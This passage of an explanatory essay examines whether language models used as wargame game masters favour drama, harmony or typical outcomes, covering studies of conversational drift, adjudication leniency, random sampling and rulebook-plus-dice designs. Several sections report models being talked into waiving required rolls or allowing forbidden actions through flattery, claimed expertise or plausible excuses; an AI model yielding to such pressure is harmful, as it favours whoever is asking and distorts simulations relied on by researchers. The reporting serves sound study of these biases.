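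Twelve of the 21 scaffolded sessions were still open at the end, compared with none of the 21 plain ones. The scaffold worked in all nine sessions with official models of at least 12 billion parameters and in none of the sessions with the smallest models.

This is weaker support for the agreeable view than it looks because of how "open" is defined. A session counts as open if the characters agree on a concrete future task or commitment, and as closed if they finish the deal, one gives in, or one flatly refuses. By this definition, an angry refusal closes a session and a friendly bargain about the roof leaves it open. Paying and leaving is also the most natural outcome in the version where Artai has the money. The experiment has no human comparison to show how often such scenes should stay open, and its models are small by current standards. It shows that a scaffold can change how a scene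 closes, but it had no game master and is not a clean measure of harmony.

### How small leans add up

In a long simulation, a slight tendency towards agreement could grow, because each turn becomes part of the text that shapes the next one. Suppose friendliness has a score of 0 at a neutral level, and each turn keeps 90% of the previous turn's friendliness and adds 0.05 of its own:

next turn = 0.9 × this turn + 0.05

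Starting from neutral, the score reaches about 0.2 after five turns and 0.44 after twenty, then levels off at 0.5, ten times the lean that a single turn adds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a test of single rulings could miss a bias that dominates a long run. The same arithmetic applies to hostility, so feedback strengthens whatever lean a model has.

Conversations between copies of the same model are an extreme case. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless exchanges of symbols, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tendencies. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*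 (2026), models from four developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B) all reached this kind of state in the first half of a conversation and stayed there.

Giving models opposed roles doesn't prevent drift. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. When both sides were the same model, the debates moved towards a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. But different models ended up with different styles, so drift doesn't always make them friendlier.

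Adding more characters may make events even more agreeable. When Bian and colleagues increased the size of a chat group from 2 to 32 characters, using a small Llama model, the tone became steadily more positive once the group had more than five members.

In a simulation with a game master, the feedback would also pass through the record of events. A generous ruling would lead the players to make concessions, and the next ruling would build on those. However, players in a wargame have conflicting goals, unlike two chatbots talking without a task, and a game master can introduce bad news from outside. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the drift toward agreeableness remains under those conditions.

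### Do game masters do the same?

These results would apply to game masters only if the habit affects events as well as tone, since a model can describe a massacre in tactful prose. The habit would also have to persist when the model decides the outcome of someone else's attempted action, rather than speaking as a character or inventing a whole plot.

Game masters' events would also have to be compared with real life instead of human fiction. They could be much less violent than a film and still be too violent for a simulation of real borders.

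The hardest question is whom an agreeable game master would please, since a simulation, unlike a story with one reader, has players who want different things. If a player orders an attack, the ruling that most pleases that player is that the attack succeeds. Pleasing the player then conflicts with keeping the peace, so a preference for one is poor evidence of a preference for the other.

Post-training does not make even players uniformly gentle. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scored how faithfully models played 800 fictional characters. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. But models often replaced a villain's scheming with crude aggression. A simulation full of such players might therefore contain too much open hostility and too little quiet manipulation.

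The most direct test of game masters supports the idea that they are too lenient towards players. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rule on actions in a tabletop horror game. The rules require a dice roll when an action is risky and failure would matter, while routine actions succeed without one. Each model ruled on 5,376 attempts, of which 4,608 needed a roll, according to experienced human game masters who had checked the cases.

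On average, the models waived 9.26% of required rolls, giving the player an automatic success, and demanded a roll for only 0.08% of routine actions. The errors almost all favoured the player, although the comparison is a little unfair because the routine cases were chosen to be free of risk and were probably easier.

The wording of the attempt made a large difference. Chen and colleagues wrote each attempt in four ways, and the average error rates were:

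| How the player describes the action | Errors |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 3.63% |
| Playing down the risk | 6.78% |
| Claiming expertise | 9.58% |
| Giving a plausible but irrelevant reason | 17.05% |

For example, a player who claims that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb is much more likely to be allowed to climb it without a roll. GPT-5.4 made errors on 43% of attempts that came with such a reason. Overall error rates ranged from 2.47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 18.17% for GPT-5.4, and newer models were not reliably better. The two models built for reasoning did no better than the others, which weakens the hope raised by Bian and colleagues' results that reasoning would help.

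The effect on outcomes is smaller than the error rate. If the required rolls would succeed half the time, waiving 9.26% of them raises the player's success rate from 50% to about 55%. Over a plan with five risky steps that must all succeed, the chance of success would rise from about 3% to 5%. Language-model players may well give plausible reasons for their actions unprompted, so the plain-statement figure could be too optimistic for a simulation.

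This leniency does not make the simulated world more harmonious. The tested skills include brawling and handguns, so some of the unearned successes are acts of violence. Chen and colleagues left out persuasion and intimidation, the skills that most affect whether a quarrel ends in a settlement, because human game masters disagree too much about them.

Other systems show that game masters can be strict. In *CriticaLLM*, a separate model checks each action before the game master narrates it. The developers tried eleven ways of persuading it to allow forbidden actions, including begging, flattery and lies about the rules. It usually refused, although Llama 3.3 allowed them much more often than Gemma 2. It was sometimes too strict, and once refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. However, seven of the nine people who tested the full game said it offered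 few interesting surprises or twists. An agreeable game master could explain this, but so could a design that protects the main plot from the players.

Explicit rules seem to help. In *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), seven models simulated software tools, with the system's current state and the tool's code in the prompt. Every model correctly left the state unchanged in all 20 cases where an action should fail. Twenty cases are few, though, and an error condition in code is much clearer than a judgment about whether a rebel general would accept an amnesty. Optimism may return when a model has to guess what others will do. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), plans for the board game Diplomacy looked more successful when simulated by a language model that did not know the other players' moves than in the real game engine. Poor guesses about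 opponents could explain this even if the model has no bias toward agreeable outcomes.

A more decisive experiment would give the same model, before and after post-training, a fixed set of players' attempts to rule on, half of them to make peace and half to start a fight. If post-training makes game masters favour harmony, attempts to make peace should succeed more often after it, and attempts to start a fight less often. If it makes them favour whoever is asking, both kinds of attempt should succeed more often. No published study seems to have tried this, but the results from Chen and colleagues fit the second possibility better.

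## The view that game masters mistake the plausible for the probable

In the Call of Cthulhu test, game masters made the most mistakes when a player gave a plausible but irrelevant reason for an action. That result fits a third view, which attributes both drama and harmony to a plausibility prior, meaning that the game master writes whatever reads as most typical for the scene. On this view, it writes a clash in a border crisis and an apology after a quarrel between colleagues because those scenes tend to go that way in print.

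Some story samples in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seem to show this habit. In all three samples, a model continued the opening line "He was still in the building" as a crime story with a detective, although the line doesn't mention a crime. The detective is named Miller in two of them. The model was writing stories, but a game master that receives a line about a patrol near a border could fill in the usual continuation in the same way.

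The view would explain why some studies find too much trouble and others find too many pleasant outcomes. But it risks fitting any result, because a defender can explain a clash as typical of thrillers and a quiet month as typical of borders. Testing the view requires measuring typicality before looking at the rulings. One possible measure is the probability that a language model assigns to a text before post-training.

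### Good stories and their odds

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented two errors in human judgment that resemble this habit. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This can't be right, because every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A)

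In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the odds of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the Soviet Union and the United States. Their estimates were higher than those of a second group, which was asked about a break in relations for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

Base-rate neglect is the habit of judging a case by how well it fits a description while ignoring how common such cases are.

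Both errors could appear in a single ruling. Suppose a government offers an amnesty to a rebel commander, and the game master has to decide what happens in the next month. Suppose also that 10% of such commanders surrender within a month and 90% give no answer. The game master considers an outcome in which the commander, shaken by a brother's capture, secretly contacts the governor and then crosses the river at night to surrender. Say the capture has a 30% chance of shaking the commander, a shaken commander has a 40% chance of contacting the governor, and contact leads to surrender half the time. The whole story then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%.

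Each step makes the next one easier to believe, so adding steps makes the story more convincing even though it also makes it less likely. "The commander has not replied" is fifteen times as probable, but it is vague and gives a reader nothing to picture. A game master that compares the two by how well they read will choose the surrender. If it also rates this surrender as more likely than a surrender for any reason, it commits the conjunction fallacy.

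Now add a clue. The rebels have stopped attacking convoys, which happens before 80% of surrenders but also in 20% of the other cases. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a surrender:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

A game master that neglects the base rate would judge by how well the clue fits a surrender, and act as if the chance of surrender were closer to 80%.

A game master that has decided on a surrender has to invent the details, because real surrenders also happen in some particular way. It makes a mistake when it decides whether a surrender happens based on how appealing its details would be.

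One defence of the people in these experiments also applies to game masters. Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggested that people take the question to be about plausibility, not formal probability, as Zaroukian recounts in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*. An instruction to write what happens next doesn't mention odds, and a plausible continuation is a reasonable response to it, so the fault may lie partly in the prompt.

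A designer is unlikely to notice the problem by reading transcripts, because a plausibility prior produces transcripts that read well. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that believable dialogue from a model acting as a player does not establish that the model is a valid stand-in for human decision-making.

### Why training could favour typical answers

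Zhang and colleagues propose that raters prefer familiar text and that post-training turns this preference into a narrower range of answers. They split the reward for an answer into two parts:

reward = true quality + α × log p

Here p is the answer's probability under the model before preference training, and α measures how much raters favour typical text. The paper also includes a noise term, but it cancels because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

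The optimum of post-training, as before, multiplies p by exp(reward/β). The typicality part of the reward contributes exp(α log p / β), which equals p to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the original p gives:

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power matters. Any positive α makes the power greater than one. The derivation is correct if training reaches the exact optimum. The assumption of equal quality also fits game masters fairly well, because a rater who sees one ruling on an invented crisis usually has no grounds for calling another outcome wrong.

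Squaring the probabilities turns 70/30 odds into 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16 after rescaling. Rare events become proportionally much less likely, since a small chance p falls to roughly p². The table shows how often an event would appear at least once in a run of 50 independent turns.

| True chance per turn | Chance at power two | Runs with the event, true odds | Runs with the event, power two |
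|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 99% | 46% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 92% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 39% | 0.5% |

A researcher who ran a hundred such simulations would expect the 1% event in about 39 of them at the true odds. With the squared odds, it would most likely never appear, and the researcher could not tell from the transcripts that it was missing.

Sharpening alone makes a simulated world duller, so the view can explain drama only by including the reporting bias from pretraining. If 60% of texts about border standoffs contain a clash, squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the chance of a clash to 69%, however rare clashes are in reality. If most texts end in agreement, sharpening makes agreement more likely instead. In the most coherent version of this single-cause view, post-training exaggerates a bias that comes from pretraining.

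Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the model used to measure typicality. In four other preference datasets, one of them scored by GPT-4 instead of people, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

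These values of α cannot go straight into the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token (a short fragment of text), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, which moves 70/30 odds to 71/29. A power of two would require a β of about 0.006. The preference is real, but its measured size doesn't establish that rulings come anywhere near squaring the probabilities.

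Tuned models do lose variety, though. Zhang and colleagues had the model Tulu-3 continue poems at successive stages of its training, and scored how much the results differed from one another. The score was 45.4% before tuning, 20.8% after training to imitate sample answers, and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came from the imitation stage, which the formula doesn't describe.

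Not every tuned model becomes too uniform. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than the data they should match, and the direction of the error depends on the model and the dataset. A designer can't assume that a particular game master overstates the chance of likely outcomes.

Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask a model for several answers and a probability for each. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states this way, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, while ordinary prompts kept returning California and Texas. But even if this method restored a game master's pretraining odds, the game master would still have the bias it learned in pretraining.

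Stating the probabilities may not matter much, either. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers to simple questions when asked to list up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities.

### Can models draw at random?

A game master that knew the true odds would still need to choose outcomes at those odds. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested several model families and sizes and found that models failed to make random choices that matched their own probability estimates. The most powerful models could convert a supplied random seed into the right distribution, so they could do the mathematics when given a source of randomness.

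*Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to give one of two answers a stated share of the time. As the requested share rose, every model tested jumped from almost always giving one answer to almost always giving the other. The sharpening formula produces the same jump when the power is very large. A game master that behaved this way would produce no clashes at all when the chance of one was 3%, even if its prompt stated that figure.

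Results depend heavily on whether the model can see its earlier draws. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), ten of eleven models failed every test when each draw came from a separate request. The models did somewhat better when they wrote many draws in one list, because they could correct the balance as they went. Simulated people's heights were also much too similar, with a standard deviation of about 1 to 6 cm when the prompt called for 10. This makes extreme heights far too rare. If heights follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people should be more than 20 cm taller than average, but with a standard deviation of 5 cm only about 3 in 100,000 would be.

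*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Larger models generated samples well, and in some cases their samples matched the target distribution more closely than a true random sampler's did. This is slightly suspicious, because random samples contain streaks and gaps. The models also did worse with conditional distributions, in which the odds of one thing depend on another. Every ruling involves conditional odds, because they depend on the state of the world and on what the player attempts.

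A game master in a simulation with memory probably falls somewhere between the two test conditions. If it has access to its earlier rulings, it may avoid a second coup because it has just written one. The overall frequency of coups might then look right but their timing would be wrong, because real crises often come in clusters.

The closest of these tests to a game master's job involved a slot machine. *Prompting Luck* (Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander, 2026) replaced the machine's random number generator with gpt-oss:20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The machine had three reels with ten numbers each, and a fair version would pay out on 1% of spins. The model produced 11 wins with no context in the prompt and 1,029 when the prompt explained the player's credits. A fair machine's odds would have been the same in both cases, though these are raw counts, so part of the gap may come from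 differences in game length.

Explaining the credits could help the player for any of three reasons. An agreeable game master would let the player win, a dramatic one would favour a jackpot, and a plausible one might copy written accounts of gambling, in which wins are probably over-represented. Another finding fits the plausibility view better, because the model responded to a cue only when it belonged in a gambling scene. When Bergqvist and colleagues mentioned that 10 was a lucky number, it made up about 15 to 16% of all the numbers generated, against 1.7% and 8.8% in comparable set-ups without the hint. Mentioning ten o'clock had no such effect.

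An older result is close to what the formula predicts, but it is weak evidence for it. Zaroukian showed GPT-4o mini a record of 100 coin flips or draws from a bag, split 70/30, and asked for the next ten outcomes. The model predicted the more common outcome 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls, while squaring would give 84%. But the model often miscounted the record, and the prompt asked for predictions, not a random sample, and the best way to predict is to name the common outcome every time.

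### A best guess is not a draw

That difference between predicting and sampling matters for current models too. In *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, predicted all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. They could search the web for team news. On average they were right 63.9% of the time, about as often as someone who always backed the bookmaker's favourite.

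The predictions are odd when taken together. Twenty-seven matches were level after 90 minutes, but each model predicted only 8 to 14 draws. The models also predicted 2–1, the stereotypical football score, for 28% of their exact scores.

Each prediction may have been sensible. A draw is seldom the most likely of the three possible results, so a forecaster who has to pick one result should seldom pick a draw. But a game master that ruled on the tournament in the same way would be making a mistake, because its rulings become the results. Its world would have at most about half the real number of draws, even though every ruling was defensible.

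Predicting an outcome well requires a different strategy from sampling one well. At 70/30 odds, a forecaster who always picks the favourite is right 70% of the time, while one who picks at random according to the true odds is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If developers reward models for correct answers, they encourage the first strategy, but a Simulationist needs the second. So even a model with no preference for familiar text could choose the likelier outcome too often, because it treats each ruling as a question with a right answer.

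### The same models forecast well

Language models are no longer poor forecasters, which is evidence against the view that they confuse the plausible with the probable in general. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

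The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

AI forecasting bots rely on base rates instead of neglecting them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that an AI forecaster has time to ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates. It also concedes that these systems sometimes misapply probability or place too much confidence in their reasoning.

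This refutes the broadest version of the plausibility view, in which the models cannot tell what is likely, but it doesn't show that game masters judge likelihood well. The ten best bots are carefully built systems, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Forecasting bots can look up news and past cases, whereas a game master often rules on an invented country in a few sentences and isn't asked for a numerical estimate.

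The remaining, narrower claim is that a model can state good odds when asked but fails to follow them when it narrates. A designer could check this by asking a model for the odds of a clash in the border standoff and then having it rule on the same case a few hundred times. If it put the chance of a clash at 3% but wrote one in 24% of its rulings, the narration would be adding drama. If it wrote none in 300 rulings, it would be choosing the likely outcome more often than its own odds imply. The comparison wouldn't show whether 3% was correct, but it doesn't need a historical record, so it also works for invented countries.

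### Forecasting inside a story

Eleven of twelve models forecast worse inside Lu's scripts with Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, which is evidence that forecasting skill does suffer. Pham and Cunningham (2024) had earlier found the reverse in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*. They used versions of ChatGPT whose training data stopped in September 2021 and asked about events in 2022, putting each question 100 times directly and 100 times as a request for a scene. In the scenes about the Academy Awards, a family watches the ceremony on television and a presenter announces the winner.

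The table shows how often GPT-4 named the real winner.

| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | 25% | 100% |
| Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress | 35% | 99% |
| Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the gain came from getting GPT-4 to answer at all. Asked directly about the best actor, it refused to choose almost half the time and named several people in another 26% of cases. Of the 26 replies that named one person, 19 (73%) named Will Smith, who won. That share is far above the 19% in the table. The study is also old, and current models, which forecast in tournaments, rarely need a story to make a prediction.

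The stories were impressive forecasts, but they varied too little to simulate the awards well. GPT-4 gave the supporting actor award to Troy Kotsur in all 100 stories, though with six months to go his chance was surely below 100%. The older GPT-3.5 was nearly as uniform but chose the wrong winner, J. K. Simmons, in 83 stories. Stories didn't always have this effect, since GPT-4's best actress winners were spread over several nominees.

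The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Pham and Cunningham scored single winners while Lu scored stated probabilities. A story can make a model pick the favourite, which helps when the favourite wins, and still make its estimate of the favourite's chances less accurate.

A model may also treat a scene set in the future as fiction from the start. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a weakly held belief that GPT-3.5 did this, based on informal trials in which it seemed to write as a present-day person even when told otherwise. Most simulations require the model to describe such a scene, set in a month that has not happened yet.

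Small choices in the story can change the facts in it. Pham and Cunningham also had ChatGPT write speeches that listed monthly inflation figures. When the speaker was an unnamed economist lecturing to students, the figures were mostly wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, GPT-4's range of figures for every month included the rate consumers expected, though it tracked actual inflation less well. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Powell's figures lower and less accurate. In a simulation, the game master may write such a speech. Unless inflation is a grounded variable, the figure it chooses to suit the speaker then becomes the inflation rate for every later ruling.

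## The view that rules, dice and settings can control the bias

The inflation figure in Powell's speech could become a fact because nothing outside the model fixed it. The fourth view treats this as a design fault that a designer can repair. A model may have a prior towards drama, agreement or whatever is typical, but the prior affects only the decisions the designer leaves to the model. If a rulebook supplies the starting odds, a die picks the outcome and code keeps the records, a biased model can distort few of the decisions.

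Wargamers have worked on this problem for two centuries, because human officials also have habits and favourites. A recent experiment found that their methods make game masters much more consistent. It is far less clear whether the methods also make rulings more accurate.

### From tables to judgment

Kriegsspiel, the game that Lieutenant von Reisswitz presented to the Prussian chief of staff in the 1820s, resolved combat with tables. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes one kind of table that gave the casualties from musket fire at a certain range over a certain time. The rules were slow, and by the 1870s many officials relied on their own judgment instead, a style that became known as free Kriegsspiel. It depended on finding officials with good judgment. In War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025) quote an old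 complaint that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

Wargamers still use both styles. In rigid adjudication the game system's result is final, which is quick but fails when a player tries something the designers did not foresee. In free adjudication the officials decide from their own expertise. They can rule on anything, but Turnitsa warns that the method is slow and very open to opinion and bias. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the result of a formal system and lets the officials change it. Matrix games, which Chris Engle invented, need hardly any rules. The players argue for and against an action, an official turns the arguments into a probability, and a die roll decides the outcome.

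By these definitions, Snow Globe's game master uses free adjudication when it combines the leaders' plans into a story, and it rolls no dice.

Rigid rules don't always produce realistic variety either. Some systems apply the expected result instead of rolling a die. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun that fires 100 rounds with a 25% chance of hitting always scores 25 hits. This works for shells because there are many of them, but a single crisis can't end in an average of war and peace. If peace were always the likelier result, a system that applied the likeliest result to every crisis would never produce a war. The World Cup forecasts had too few draws for the same reason.

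In *Adjudication*, a talk at a wargaming conference, Downes-Martin (2011) questioned whether officials are neutral. He said they make up to three decisions: which outcomes are possible, which one occurred, and what the players learn about it. In small battles, physics and records of past fighting determine the range of outcomes. But nobody has fought an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so there are no records, and the officials have to decide how the world works although they know no more about it than the players do. Downes-Martin called them "dominant players" whose beliefs drive the game. In the journal version, also titled *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), he attributed unreliable results partly to the mistaken belief that officials are impartial.

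His remedy was to study the officials in the same way as the players, by recording what they believed and why they ruled as they did. This is easier with a language model than with a general, because a researcher can give a model the same case a hundred times, each time with no record of the earlier runs.

### One roll, two rulings

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) is a study of this kind on language models acting as game masters. It uses 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Players in seven roles, including the investigators and a regulator, try to establish what the agents intended and decide what to do next. The players followed a script, so they did not react to the rulings.

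Each action comes with arguments for and against it and with the player's own estimate of its chance of success. The rulebook turns the estimate into a difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) / 5 + 1

The formula rounds to a whole number, so a stated 60% gives a difficulty of 9. Under the rulebook, the modifier is the number of arguments in favour minus the number against, limited to 3 in either direction and adjusted for the player's resources. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

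In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets the difficulty at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the total of 12 succeeds. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own numbers for the same action, it chose a difficulty of 12 and added nothing, so the same roll of 10 failed.

Across many actions, the share of changed outcomes shows roughly how far apart two sets of odds are. In the example, the rulebook required a roll of at least 7, a 70% chance, and Gemini required at least 12, a 45% chance. The two rulings disagree only on rolls of 7 to 11, which come up 25% of the time, matching the 25-percentage-point gap between their odds.

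Epstein compared four methods on the same actions and the same rolls:

| Method | Who sets the odds |
|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook, from the player's estimate and arguments |
| Semi-Rigid | A model that starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them, giving reasons |
| Free | A model that sets its own numbers and treats the player's estimate as one more claim |
| Panel | Four models that rule freely and separately, with the median of their odds deciding |

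To measure the noise floor, Epstein had two models rule on all the actions again. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed.

| Game master | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In the border standoff, even a perfect game master's rulings differed 18% of the time, because it had to draw the outcomes itself. Here the die supplies the chance and shows the same number in both runs, so a game master that set the same odds twice would make the same rulings. The 15.9% therefore comes entirely from changes in Opus's odds, which typically moved by something like 16 percentage points for a given action between runs.

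The rulebook's numbers made both models more consistent, by 13.0 points for Opus and 7.4 for Gemini, and the difference didn't reverse in any of the nine games. Copying alone doesn't explain this, because under the Semi-Rigid method Opus was more consistent than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16.4% of rulings, compared with Gemini's 92.9%. A starting number seems to help even when the model changes it.

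Replacing one model with the other mattered less. It changed 17.5% of outcomes under the Free method and 7.7% under Semi-Rigid, in both cases only about 3 points more than rerunning the same model did. Nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. The repeat runs also came six weeks after the first ones, so model updates could have added to the variation between runs.

### More consistent, but just as generous

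The fourth view is about controlling bias as well as noise. The next table compares the average chance of success under each method, how many of the 378 outcomes differed from the rulebook's, and how the total number of successes changed.

| Who set the odds | Average chance of success | Outcomes changed | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players | 0.585 | – | – |
| Rulebook | 0.743 | – | – |
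| Opus 5, Semi-Rigid | 0.691 | 19 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Semi-Rigid | 0.753 | 18 | +8 |
| Opus 5, Free | 0.745 | 47 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Free | 0.672 | 44 | −20 |
| Panel | 0.754 | 40 | +8 |

Including two further runs that called Opus in a different way, the models' averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. The method had no consistent effect on this average, since moving from Semi-Rigid to Free made Opus more generous and Gemini less generous.

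The panel changed 40 outcomes but added only 8 successes, because it turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Someone who checked only the success rate would miss most of these changes. In a simulation with several factions, they could decide who wins. For the two free game masters, however, a little over half of the departures from the rulebook were just noise in their own rulings.

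Every game master gave players better chances than they had estimated for themselves. Applying the rulebook without a model raised the chances just as much, so this need not be the leniency seen in the Call of Cthulhu test. The increase seems to come from the rulebook's modifier, which in the worked example was 2 and raised the player's estimate of 60% to 70%. On average, the rulebook added about 16 percentage points to players' estimates, or roughly three steps on the die. Players have an obvious reason to list more arguments for an action than against it, since this raises their chance of success under the rulebook.

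The experiment doesn't show which odds were right, because there is no record of what would have happened. The players' odds may have been too low, or the rules' odds too high. Epstein says the results measure how much rulings move, not how accurate they are. A planned test in which two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions, without seeing the models' rulings, would at least provide a comparison. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy whose exercise the experiment used, and the consultancy could profit if these methods became popular.

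A Simulationist would worry most that Epstein's rulebook starts from the player's claimed chance of success, whereas traditional rigid adjudication uses tables that don't depend on what a player claims. Under the Semi-Rigid method, the difficulty Gemini set closely followed the player's estimate, with a correlation of −0.93, compared with −0.31 under Free. The correlation is negative because a higher claimed chance means a lower difficulty. An anchored game master may therefore be very consistent and still easy to exploit, since a player could get better odds just by claiming them. The scripted players could not try this, but language-model players might do it unintentionally if they overestimate their own plans.

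Using a panel of models doesn't solve this either. The panel's members came from four developers, and dropping any one of them changed only 3.8% of outcomes, so the results didn't depend heavily on any single model. But a median can't remove a bias that all the members share, and models that learned from similar text may well share one. The panel also gave no useful warning of doubtful cases. The spread of its members' odds was almost unrelated to whether an outcome differed from the rulebook's (a correlation of 0.02). Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

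Epstein combines the members' numbers by taking the median of their chances of success, because the difficulties alone can exaggerate disagreement. In one case the four models chose difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12. Their modifiers were 3, 3, 9 and 6, so the chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, and the median was 65%.

The experiment also gives a practical way to judge how fragile a simulation's conclusions are, which is to count the rulings behind each one. One published finding, that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, depends on only 15 rulings. It occurred in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games changed every time a model ruled again. Another finding, that a condition on releasing future agents is adopted, depends on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every game master's first run,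 and only one repeat lowered it, to eight. A large number of rulings makes a finding less sensitive to random errors, but it doesn't correct the bias if a game master favours cooperation in all of them.

### Prompts, goals and temperature

Designers can also change how a game master behaves without a rulebook full of odds. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a wargame experiment in which AI first played a complete game alone, with "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures". This fits the dramatic view fairly well, though the failures concerned procedure and not necessarily drama. In a later phase, with people taking part, the team gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and rule compliance and the clarity of rulings improved significantly, though the centre gives no figures.

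The players' instructions also affect outcomes, and it is easy to blame the game master for their effects. In War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report that two simulated nuclear powers avoided war in a border dispute, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Giving that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their result concerns models as players, but it suggests that a designer who sees too many wars should check the players' goals before changing the game master.

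Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next words, needs more caution. Lowering it can reduce the noise floor, but going from 1 to 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next fragment of text and rescales the results. This sharpening makes rare events disappear. The danger is smaller if the model only states the odds and a die decides the outcome, because the variety then comes from the die.

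### Rolling outside the model

These ideas suggest a procedure that separates the parts of a ruling:

1. Before anyone knows the result, the game master lists the outcomes that could follow, including the possibility that nothing happens.
2. The designer sets the odds of each outcome from a reference class, a set of comparable real cases.
3. Ordinary code draws a random number and picks the outcome.
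4. The game master receives the outcome and writes an account of it.

In the invented border standoff, the odds for the month are 90% for no change, 7% for a settlement and 3% for a clash. Code draws a number from 1 to 100, where 1 to 90 means no change, 91 to 97 means a settlement, and 98 to 100 means a clash. If the draw is 34, the standoff doesn't change, and the game master has to describe a quiet month even if an ambush would make a better story.

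No published study seems to have tested whether the whole procedure controls bias, but there is evidence on its parts. The strongest evidence supports drawing the number outside the model. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* includes a test with a 70% event, which is close to a typical ruling. When each draw came from a separate request, only one of eleven models was within 2 percentage points of the correct frequency. Five missed it by about 32 points, roughly the error of a model that always names the likelier outcome.

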